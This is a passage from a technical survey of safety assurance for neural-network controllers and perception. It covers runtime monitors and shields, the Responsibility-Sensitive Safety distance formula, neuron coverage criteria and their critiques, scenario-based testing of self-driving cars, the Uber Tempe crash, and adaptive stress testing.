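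Their generator imitates the pictures better than earlier ones, but they state that no formal guarantee connects it to a camera. Experiments with real vehicles can test that connection. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) verified a small racing car with a neural controller. They found that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour in surroundings similar to the modelled ones, and recorded fault patterns in the car's laser distance sensor.

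### Contracts for perception

A perception contract limits how far the perception network's estimate may be from the true state. Engineers then prove that the vehicle is safe with any estimate within that limit, so they don't have to model the pictures.

Suppose the car in the lane now uses a network's estimate of x from a camera image, which is wrong by at most e metres. The car moves by half the estimate, so its new distance from the centre is at most half its old distance plus e/2. If it starts within 1 metre of the centre and e is 1 or less, it always stays within 1 metre. The network therefore needs to be accurate to within 1 metre, a requirement people can write without mentioning pixels.

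The limit can depend on conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) describes an algorithm that uses data and the safety requirement to work out where a contract can hold. The paper applies it to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through gates. The algorithm can also identify conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun.

Contracts address the problem of specifying pictures well, because they state the requirement in terms an engineer can judge. But half of the argument still depends on testing, because researchers check only on collected data whether the real perception system obeys its contract, as *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) acknowledges. A rare kind of picture missing from that data could still cause the system to violate the contract.

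### Guarding a network that nobody has proved

The other route is to restrict what the network can do instead of proving how it behaves. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

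For the braking car, the simple controller could brake fully. At 20 m/s, the car needs 25.2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.05 seconds, the car can travel another metre before the next check, so the monitor must take over when the distance falls to 26.2 metres. Until then, the network can give any command. Proving that the car stops in time takes only school physics, and the proof holds as long as the measurements and the braking figure are right.

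Shields work in a similar way, but they block individual actions instead of handing over control. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues described them for learned policies in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). An algorithm uses a human-written safety rule and a model of the surroundings to find the states from which the system can stay safe whatever the surroundings do. The shield then blocks any action that could take the system out of those states.

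For example, suppose a learned policy fills a 100-litre tank through a valve that adds up to 20 litres a minute and must stay open for at least three minutes. If nothing drains the tank, the shield has to stop the policy from opening the valve whenever the tank holds more than 40 litres, because opening it could add 60. A rule that only stopped the policy from opening the valve when the tank was full could still let the tank overflow.

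A verifier can also try to prove that the network never chooses an action the guard would reject. If it succeeds, the vehicle is safe for unlimited time without the guard. However, the properties to prove are often nonlinear. The braking rule, for instance, contains the square of the speed.

### A distance rule for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies the same idea to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). It contains rules for following, changing lanes, right of way and limited visibility. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the smallest safe distance is

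d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f that of the front car. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate by up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at no more than B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs.

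Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, ρ is 1 second, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it brakes and 60.5 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 56.5 metres. If the gap becomes smaller than this, the rule requires the rear car to brake, whatever its network outputs.

The formula is simple to enforce, but people have to choose its numbers. If b is 6 instead of 4, the safe distance falls to 36 metres. On a wet road where the car can only brake at 3 m/s², it rises to 77 metres, and a car that keeps a 56.5-metre gap could crash. A very cautious choice also causes problems, because other drivers will move into the gap and force the car to brake again.

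### Using a network only where it matches the table

ACAS Xu already has a trusted reference, the lookup table. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) keeps a small part of that table as a backup for the networks. The table's grid lines divide the possible encounters into boxes. For each box, a verifier checks whether the table allows every advisory the network can give there. If the proof fails, the designers store the table's entries for that box. In flight, a small program checks whether the encounter falls into a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table; otherwise, it uses the network.

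This means that a network that makes more mistakes needs more memory for stored entries, but doesn't make the system less safe. The trial covered aircraft that had already lost vertical separation and flew at fixed speeds, which gave 304,000 boxes. A fast bound-propagation tool took about 15 minutes, and slower complete verifiers then needed at least two days for the boxes it had left undecided. Covering the full range of conditions would have required about 37 billion boxes.

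Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built open versions of the design for two simplified collision-avoidance systems. Their best networks gave the right answer for at least 97% of the table's entries. The combined system was nearly a thousand times smaller than the table in one case and more than ten times smaller in the other. They compared the network with the table at every grid point, so the result is fully correct at those points. Unlike the 2021 proofs, this check does not cover the space between grid points, where aircraft also fly.

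Both designs define "correct" as matching the table, so any mistake in the table remains. The network may also not be needed. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes compressing the table by storing it as a graph of yes-or-no questions and merging the repeated parts. It reports large memory savings and no approximation errors.

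### Guards depend on sensors and rules

Every guard relies on measurements, which can be wrong. If the braking car's monitor measures 26.2 metres to the obstacle when the true distance is 24.2, it brakes as designed, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 4 m/s. If the monitor uses the same camera network as the controller, one misread image can cause errors in both. Giving the monitor a separate sensor, such as radar, makes a shared error less likely.

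A monitor can also allow for the perception error. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* proposes using a perception contract during operation to find every state that fits the current observation, then acting as if the most dangerous one were true. With a limit of 2 metres on the error, the monitor would brake at a reading of 28.2 metres, which protects the car only if the contract's limit is right.

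There may also be no trusted response to switch to. An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a car usually can, and a car that brakes fully on a motorway may be hit from behind. A distance rule also can't protect a pedestrian the car hasn't detected, and the detector is usually another neural network.

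## Testing a network by coverage

Most of the detectors that these guards rely on are too large to verify by proof and too hard to specify, so engineers test them and have to decide when they have tested enough. For ordinary software, engineers usually judge this by code coverage, a record of which parts of the program the tests have run.

### What an unexecuted branch reveals

Suppose the braking monitor contains the instruction "if the obstacle is close and the car is moving, brake". If no test makes the car brake, that branch has never run, so no test could have found a mistake in it. An engineer can also read the branch and work out which situation the tests are missing, or delete the branch if it serves no requirement.

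Branch coverage requires only one test that brakes and one that doesn't. If the first has a close obstacle and a moving car, and the second has neither, both pass even if the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and". Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter. For each condition, the tests must include a pair in which changing that condition alone changes the decision. Three tests achieve this here:

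| Obstacle close | Car moving | Brake |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no |
| yes | no | no |

With "or", the program would also brake in the last two tests, so these tests would reveal the mistake. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough for MC/DC. Safety-critical airliner software must meet this criterion. Even with so few tests, many developers of airliner software called MC/DC difficult and exorbitantly expensive in an industry survey that Hayhurst and Veerhusen describe in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*.

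### From branches to neurons

Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because every input goes through the same lines of arithmetic. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that ten random inputs ran all the code in each of 15 networks. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. With outputs rescaled to between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered at most 33.1% of the neurons in any network, and no more than 1.5% in the large image classifiers.

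The argument for neuron coverage is an analogy with a program that has a hidden branch. If the program fails only for one particular number, random tests will almost never find the fault. Similarly, a network might have one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red, and mistake a face with a red nose for a car. Ordinary test pictures rarely include such a face, but neuron coverage doesn't require one either, because an ordinary face and a red car activate the two neurons separately.

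The DeepXplore tool needs at least two networks trained for the same task, and a picture to which they all give the same label, c. It picks one network at random and one neuron that no test has activated yet. It then changes the pixels step by step to increase

(the other networks' scores for c) − λ₁·(the chosen network's score for c) + λ₂·(the neuron's output).

The first two terms push the chosen network towards a different answer from the others, and the third activates the neuron. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. When the networks disagree, the tool keeps the picture as a test, because at least one of them is probably wrong. Rules written by people keep the pictures plausible. These rules allow the tool to lighten or darken the whole picture, cover one rectangle of it, or add small black patches that look like dirt on the lens.

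The tool tested 15 networks, including steering networks and malware detectors, and found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each from 2,000 starting inputs. One steering network correctly turned left on a bend, but turned right, into the guard rail, when the picture was slightly darker.

The benefit of coverage is less clear. In three runs on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues compared the search with and without the neuron term. The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point but reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%. They still preferred to include it because the pictures were more diverse. However, they measured diversity as the average distance from the starting picture, which shows how much the pictures changed, not whether they exposed more kinds of mistake. Using the other networks as checkers seems to have found most of the faults.

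### Full coverage and a missed fault

Tests can reach full neuron coverage and still miss a violation, as the two-neuron network used earlier to explain proof shows. Its output is y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose the requirement is y ≤ 1.5. The single test (0.5, 0) makes both sums 0.5, so both neurons are active and neuron coverage is 100%. The test passes because the output is 1, but the input (1, 0) gives y = 2, which violates the requirement.

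Later criteria are stricter. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) starts from the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training. Its k-section coverage divides this range into k parts and counts the parts that the tests reach, while its boundary coverage counts how often the tests push neurons outside the range. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) adapts MC/DC. One of its criteria, sign-sign coverage, requires two tests for a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers. Both neurons must switch on or off from one test to the other, while the rest of the earlier neuron's layer doesn't switch.

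The table gives tests that fully satisfy three criteria on the small network, assuming that each neuron's output ranged from 0 to 2 in training and that y counts as "on" when it is above zero.

| Criterion | Tests (x₁, x₂) | Outputs y |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | (0.5, 0) | 1 |
| Two-section coverage | (0.7, 0.5), (0.7, −0.5) | 1.4, 1.4 |
| Sign-sign coverage | (−0.5, 0), (0, 0.5), (0, −0.5) | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |

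Every test passes even though the requirement is false. Dividing the range into four sections would expose this fault, because any output in the top section, from 1.5 to 2, breaks the requirement by itself. Boundary coverage would always be zero, because no input can push these neurons outside their range.

The tester therefore has to choose k without knowing where the faults are. *NPC* (2022) points out that a coarse criterion can miss some of a network's decision logic, while a fine one needs a huge number of inputs. With 1,000 sections per neuron, the 300 ReLUs of one ACAS Xu network would give 300,000 targets, and covering them all would still leave most combinations of neurons untested.

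### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

A short paper, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), suggested that the early successes had another cause. It found adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network err, throughout the finely divided space that the coverage criteria define, while natural examples were very sparse there. A search designed to fool the network would then find faults whether or not it raised coverage. The evidence was preliminary, but another paper that year, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, reached the conclusion in its title.

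Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* To raise coverage, they added a term to two standard methods of creating adversarial examples that spreads activity more evenly over a layer's neurons. They used eight networks for digits, small photographs and steering to generate 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each. They compared each suite's coverage with its success rate, the share of its pictures that the network got wrong.

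Eight networks, two attack methods and four thresholds gave 64 combinations. The correlation between coverage and success rate was both strong and positive in only two of them. It was negative in 33, and eight had no correlation to report. Changing only the threshold could reverse the correlation's sign. For one digit network under one attack, the correlation was −0.67 with a threshold of 0 and 0.76 with a threshold of 0.2. Higher coverage also went with less natural pictures in 44 combinations.

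The experiment's design probably exaggerates the harm. The added coverage term competes with the attack, so giving it more weight can weaken the attack even if coverage itself does no damage. As the weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the attack's average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. The experiment also counted only adversarial mistakes, and a detector can fail on ordinary pictures. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't claim it is useless, and the unstable correlations support their warning.

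*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) raises a more basic objection, that high coverage may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If the training pictures contain nobody in a wheelchair, the network may have no neuron that responds to wheelchairs, and a test set without wheelchairs can then cover every neuron. In ordinary code, a programmer who had thought of wheelchairs would have written a branch for them, and the same test set would leave that branch uncovered.

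### Replies from the defenders

Supporters of coverage have mostly replied by changing what they count. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on the most important neurons. *NPC* follows paths through the network that are meant to reflect how it reaches a decision. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues proposed NLC, a layer-wise criterion with no thresholds. It measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary over the test suite, and how far they vary together. NLC met eight design requirements they had set and did better than older criteria in their experiments.

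In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue that NLC isn't a proper coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. Suppose two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding tests that give 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, although the suite still includes the first two. To avoid this, Yuan and colleagues ignored any test that lowers the measure, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first, and 100 if 10 and −10 do.

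On real image classifiers, shuffling the tests changed NLC by up to 10.42%. The last layer supplied more than 89% of the total, so testers learn little from NLC about the other layers. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues also reject the common practice of judging these criteria by whether adversarial examples score higher than ordinary pictures. A suite of only rare, difficult cases could expose many faults and still leave most normal behaviour untested. This objection is fair, but it also weakens the case for coverage, since a team can't present high coverage as evidence that few faults remain.

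For language models, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven coverage criteria on open models, from BERT and GPT-2 to LLaMA. Inputs that cause errors usually raise coverage, but any unfamiliar input might do the same, so they compared error-causing inputs with inputs containing random noise. The error-causing inputs added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. Coverage was better at recognising varied test suites, succeeding in 26 of 33 configurations for one kind of diversity and 30 of 33 for another. Using coverage to guide test generation requires recording the activity of every neuron in a large model, and it produced only 4.56% more adversarial examples according to the paper's abstract, or 3.35% more according to its introduction.

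### Surprise and seeded mistakes

Surprise adequacy compares the pattern of neuron outputs for a test with the patterns for the training data. The further the test's pattern is from those in training, the more surprising the test is. Suppose the small network's training inputs were all close to (0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5), which give the two neurons outputs of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The test (1, 0) gives (1, 1), a combination that doesn't occur in training even though each neuron has had outputs close to 1, and this is the input that breaks y ≤ 1.5. To turn surprise into a coverage criterion, testers divide a chosen range of surprise values into buckets and count the buckets that their tests fill.

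Surprise is still a poor guide to relevance. An image of pure static would count as very surprising input for a pedestrian detector, but nobody needs the detector to handle it.

Mutation testing measures more directly whether tests can detect a fault. Testers put mistakes into copies of a program, called mutants, and count how many mutants the tests detect, or "kill". In the egg program, a mutant might continue subtracting only while the remainder is more than y, instead of at least y. In the test with 17 eggs and boxes of 6, this mutant still gives the right answer. With 18 eggs, it gives two boxes and six eggs left over, so that test kills it.

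For neural networks, testers can put the mistake into the training program or alter the trained network directly, as the tool DeepMutation does according to *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019). Kim and colleagues created 101 mutants of an image classifier, and the standard test set killed 44 of them. A set with small adversarial changes that didn't change the classifier's answers killed 46, although Yuan and colleagues had treated such sets as weaker. Some of the surviving mutants may be harmless, but a standard test set that misses more than half of the planted mistakes is hardly thorough. Mutation testing also depends on planting mistakes like those developers make, and no comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks exists yet.

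### Conditions that people can name

Neuron coverage, surprise and mutation testing are attractive in practice because a program can compute them for almost any network without anyone having to name the situations the network will face. But a tester who finds that a neuron has never been active still doesn't know what picture to take next.

Sorting test inputs into categories that people understand solves this problem. Suppose a team sorts its pictures of pedestrians by light (day, dusk or night), weather (dry, rain or fog) and how much of the person is hidden (nothing, part or most), which gives 27 combinations. If the team has no picture of a mostly hidden pedestrian in rain at night, that gap is as informative as an unexecuted branch in a program, because everyone can see what is missing.

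Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, so combinatorial testing usually covers only every pair of values, such as night with rain. Fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can do this for all ten conditions, but they may miss a fault that occurs only when three particular values combine. Scenario coverage, which engineers use for whole driving systems, extends the same idea to moving traffic.

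One picture per combination is also weak evidence about a network. A detector that misses one pedestrian in ten would pass a single test 90% of the time. If a detector finds the pedestrian in all of 300 representative pictures of one combination, a tester can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of such pedestrians. Testing all 27 combinations this way requires 8,100 labelled pictures.

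Testing against a list of conditions can miss failures that depend on a condition nobody thought to list. Pei and colleagues cite the crash of a Tesla whose driver-assistance system failed to recognise a trailer, partly because its white side was against a bright sky. A team could test every combination of light and weather without thinking to list a vehicle's colour against its background.

Machine learning can also supply the categories. Kim and colleagues describe input domain coverage, which trains a second network to compress each input into a short list of learned features, then counts the feature combinations that the tests reach. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection, which makes it more promising than counting neurons. However, the features have no names, so someone has to examine examples to find out what a missing combination looks like.

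### When nobody knows the right answer

Even a well-chosen test is of little use if nobody can tell whether the network passed. Hoare's two conditions make it possible to check every run of the egg program automatically. But a newly generated road picture comes without a correct steering angle, and paying people to label millions of pictures is expensive. DeepXplore needs no labels because it compares the outputs of several networks, but it reports nothing if they all miss the same pedestrian.

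Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's answers to related inputs are related as they should be. In the egg program, adding one box's worth of eggs should fill one more box and leave the remainder unchanged. With boxes of 6, the program gives two boxes and five eggs left over for 17 eggs, and three boxes and five left over for 23. A tester can check this relation without knowing the correct answer for either input.

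For steering, the relation might be that the angle should stay nearly the same when the weather changes but the road doesn't. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two tools that work this way. DeepTest transforms road pictures and uses neuron coverage to guide the search. DeepRoad uses an image-generating network to add rain or snow to a scene, and it exposed new faults without measuring coverage.

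Local robustness is also a relation of this kind. A verifier can prove it for every tiny change to one picture, while a metamorphic test tries a few much larger changes, closer to what a driver would see.

A network can satisfy such a relation and still be wrong. For example, a network that always steers straight ahead gives the same answer when rain is added to the picture. The relation itself may also be false. A car should perhaps turn more gently on snow, and no network can be expected to find a bend that the picture is too dark to show. People therefore have to decide which changes should not affect the answer, how large those changes may be, and how much the answer may vary.

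## Scenario testing of driving systems and the search for failures

The most direct way to test a self-driving car is to drive it in ordinary traffic and count the crashes. Testers don't have to list conditions in advance, because the car meets them as it drives. But serious crashes are so rare that a count of zero is weak evidence that the car is safe until it has driven an enormous distance.

### How far a car would have to drive

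Suppose a car has a probability p of killing someone in each mile. The chance of n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, testers need a distance that a car with rate p would complete without a death only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = 2.996, so

n ≈ 3/p.

The same rule gives the 300 pictures needed to show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians.

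Kalra and Paddock (2016) did this calculation for the research organisation RAND in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways to test safety.

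This is the minimum distance, and a single death during the test would raise it to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is low enough, would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, so the test miles must resemble the miles that customers will drive. It assumes that the car stays the same too, so strictly the count must restart after each software update.

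Fleets have grown considerably since 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, announced in July 2025 that its cars had passed 100 million miles without a human driver. A company could therefore cover RAND's distance, but only if its cars were already on public roads. Most ordinary miles are uneventful, so engineers have to choose which situations to test if they are to learn enough before release.

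### A cut-in, from words to bins

One situation worth testing is a cut-in, in which a slower car moves into the tested car's lane a short way ahead. Bartocci, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, call a description of such a situation in ordinary language a functional scenario. An abstract scenario states the same events formally, as relations between the cars. A logical scenario gives every adjustable quantity a range, and a concrete scenario fixes all the values so that a simulator can run it.

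For the logical version, a team might choose these parameters and divide each range into bins, which are the slices that the coverage record counts:

| Parameter | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the tested car | 10–35 m/s | 5 |
| How much slower the other car is | 0–15 m/s | 5 |
| Gap when it enters the lane | 0–60 m | 6 |
| Duration of the lane change | 2–8 s | 3 |
| Weather | dry, rain, fog, snow | 4 |

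This makes 5 × 5 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 1,800 combinations. Adding the light (day, dusk or night) and the side from which the other car comes makes 10,800, for one manoeuvre involving one other car. Some combinations are impossible. For example, if the tested car is doing 12 m/s, a car 13 m/s slower would be going backwards. So the team also has to write constraints between the parameters, as chip engineers do.

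A car can pass one test in a bin and fail another in the same bin. Suppose the tested car takes 1 second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the other car keeps its speed. If the tested car is v m/s faster, the gap shrinks by v metres before the braking starts and by another v²/8 metres before the speeds match. When a car cuts in 29 metres ahead and is 9 m/s slower, the gap shrinks by about 19 metres, leaving almost 10. When a car cuts in 21 metres ahead and is 11 m/s slower, the tested car would need about 26 metres, so the cars collide. Both tests fall into the same bins, for gaps of 20 to 30 metres and speed differences of 9 to 12 m/s.

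### Languages for scenarios

Writing 10,800 tests by hand would be tedious, so engineers use languages in which one description covers many tests. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) represents a scenario as a probability distribution from which a program draws scenes. Scenic's standard car sits at a random point on a road and faces the way the traffic flows, whereas if 12 cars were placed entirely at random, some would face sideways and others would overlap. One more line of code can put a second car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the first and up to 10 metres to either side. Users can add hard constraints, which every scene must meet, and soft ones, which need to hold only with a stated probability. A program of about 20 lines can produce any number of different traffic jams.

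A scenario written in OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry standard, specifies what has to happen, and a tool works out how. Bartocci and colleagues show an overtake described in the language, the same manoeuvre Hollander used as his example in 2017. The first car starts 10 to 20 metres behind the second in the same lane. It moves into the lane to the left, gets 1 to 10 metres ahead, and returns to the second car's lane, finishing 5 to 10 metres in front. The description contains no steering angles or speeds.

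RoadLogic, a tool built by Bartocci and colleagues, turns such a description into simulated driving. A logic solver first makes a rough plan on a grid whose cells are one metre long and one lane wide. A motion planner then moves the simulated cars along this plan with realistic physics. Finally, a monitor generated from the same description checks the recorded movements, and RoadLogic discards any run in which the described events did not happen.

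In a first experiment, RoadLogic made ten runs for each of seven descriptions, and all 70 matched their descriptions. But the runs for each description were very similar, because the solver usually made a new plan by changing only the last step of the previous one. When the researchers chose the starting distances and other parameters at random, the runs varied much more, but some failed the monitor's check or ran out of time.

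Software did many of the tasks on Hollander's list here, including generating the overtakes and recognising them, but people wrote the seven descriptions and chose the ranges. The monitor detects only whether an overtake took place. To judge whether a car drove well, engineers need a checker with its own requirements.

### Why driving rules have exceptions

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a car that turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, stops for a moment and walks on. Their requirement was that the car never come close to hitting the pedestrian. In metric temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, they wrote it as

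G(dist > 2.5 m),

where G means "at every moment" and dist is the distance from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so the limit leaves only 40 centimetres there. The side of the car is 0.95 metres from the centre, so a pedestrian more than 1.5 metres from the door can still count as a violation. Some of the violations in their track tests were of this kind, without even a near-collision.

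Measuring between the surfaces of the car and the pedestrian would fix that mistake, but better measurement can't fix most others. For example, the distance rule described earlier, with one set of numbers, requires a 56.5-metre gap at 20 m/s. If another car cuts in 30 metres ahead, the tested car breaks the rule through no fault of its own. A fair checker would give the tested car a few seconds to restore the gap, unless it sped up after the other driver had signalled. Somebody has to decide how many seconds are fair.

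Other rules are similar. A car must not cross a solid line, but it may have to if a broken-down lorry blocks the lane. It must stop at a red light unless a police officer waves it through. A checker that lacks such an exception raises false alarms, which engineers have to sort through. If they loosen the rule to avoid these alarms, the checker may pass bad driving. Hollander hoped that networks could learn some of these judgements, but people would still have to decide which driving to label as acceptable.

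In Arizona, anyone who crosses outside a crosswalk must yield to all vehicles, but drivers must still take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any roadway. An engineer who knew only the first rule might not expect a car to meet people between crosswalks.

### A requirement missing in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The design of the car's automated driving system "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

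The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier movements. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, rather than walk into the car's path.

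The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It then delayed braking for one second, a feature Uber had added to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. It was also designed not to brake at full force when this would only make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually.

The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, as long as it kept recognising the person as a pedestrian. The car also had plenty of room to stop. Braking at the system's limit would have stopped it from 44 mph in about 41 metres.

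Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and the design still had this gap. In scenario terms, one parameter, the place where a pedestrian crosses, was missing a value. If a test plan had listed "away from a crosswalk" as well as "at a crosswalk", somebody would have had to state what the car should do there. After the crash, Uber added crossing between crosswalks to the goals the software can assign to a pedestrian, and changed the software to keep the record of an object's movements when its label changes. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car started braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit her.

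The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was not the missing requirement but the operator in the driver's seat, who failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

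### Letting a program choose the tests

Once people have described a scenario, a program can choose the values to test. In 2016, Foretellix's *Machine Learning for Coverage Maximization* distinguished ordinary coverage, which can reach 100%, from measures with no upper limit. Such measures can guide a search. Novelty measures how much a test differs from all earlier ones, and criticality measures how close a run came to danger.

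In the cut-in example, suppose the first test has a 29-metre gap and a 9 m/s speed difference, which leaves almost 10 metres to spare. A search for novelty might next test a 55-metre gap in fog. A search for danger would instead test a slightly smaller gap or a slightly slower car, keep whichever change reduced the spare distance, and soon reach a crash. It might then spend the rest of its time on minor variations of that crash, which is a reason to reward novelty as well.

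Fremont and colleagues connected Scenic to VerifAI, a testing toolkit that can search in this way. One of its methods, cross-entropy optimisation, runs a batch of tests drawn from the distribution that people wrote, shifts the distribution towards the values that led to failures, and repeats. The failures can also be used for training. In one case study, a car detector did badly when one car partly hid another. The researchers replaced some of the training pictures with more of this kind, and the detector became much better at them without getting worse on ordinary pictures.

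Even random sampling can find failures that a few hand-picked tests would miss. In the right-turn scenario, Fremont and colleagues varied when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. Of the 1,294 cases they simulated, 2% broke the 2.5-metre rule. They found no simple relation between the three values and the failures. Because people chose the ranges and made every value within them equally likely, the 2% is not an estimate of how often the car would endanger real pedestrians.

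### What chip makers learned from trying this

Chip makers had already used machine learning to fill coverage gaps, with limited success. Hollander said this was because it often took too much work to set up for each design. He also saw that the learned suggestions would sometimes be illegal, and proposed letting the ordinary constraints override them.

*Efficient Bug Discovery with Machine Learning for Hardware Verification* (Shin, 2020) describes a more modest tool that engineers at the chip designer Arm used routinely. The usual random generator produces a large group of tests, each with several hundred settings. One model uses past results to estimate how likely each test is to find a bug, and another estimates how much each test differs from earlier ones. The engineers run the tests that either model selects.

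Arm reports that this was 25% more efficient than its normal process at finding bugs and 33% more efficient at finding unique ones. But the tool still depends on that process. Engineers set the constraints on the random tests, and Arm keeps running unfiltered tests because the filter doesn't explore enough and the models need fresh data whenever the design changes.

In Arm's data, fewer than 1% of tests found a bug, and the rarest bugs take the most effort to find. In *Can ML Help Verification?*, a Semiconductor Engineering panel discussion, Clark Barrett of Stanford, one of the researchers behind Reluplex, said he was sceptical that machine learning would find extremely rare bugs that are hard to trigger. Avi Ziv of IBM thought reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, was a good approach, but said it is difficult to define the reward when the target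 is unknown.

Searching for failures is easier in driving systems than in chips in one respect. The search can use the distance between two cars to measure how close it is to causing a crash, long before the first crash happens. A chip may show no sign of a bug until the exact conditions for it occur.

### Looking for the likeliest crash

A search rewarded for every crash may find implausible ones, such as a pedestrian sprinting into the side of a passing car. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most likely failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), and researchers later applied it to cars.

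At each step, the search sets conditions such as a pedestrian's movements and the errors in the car's sensors. A model written by people gives each choice a probability, and the search receives the logarithm of that probability as its reward. It receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the run with the highest total reward is the most probable one that ends in a failure.

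Suppose a pedestrian's deviation from a steady walk follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 at each step. Apart from a constant, the negative log-likelihood of a deviation of x is x²/2. A single lurch of 4 therefore adds 8, while four deviations of 1 add 2 in total. If both lead to the same crash, the gradual drift is e⁶, or about 400, times as likely under the model, so the search ranks it higher.

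People still supply the simulator, the definition of a failure and the probabilities. If real pedestrians change direction suddenly more often than they do in the model, the search will give too little weight to the resulting crashes. The most likely crash may also be one that the car could not have prevented. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Anthony Corso and colleagues changed the reward to favour crashes in which the car behaved improperly. They judged this by the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, so the search also depended on human-written rules.

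### Estimating how often a car crashes

Finding a crash does not show how often it would happen. Importance sampling can estimate this by making dangerous events more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change.

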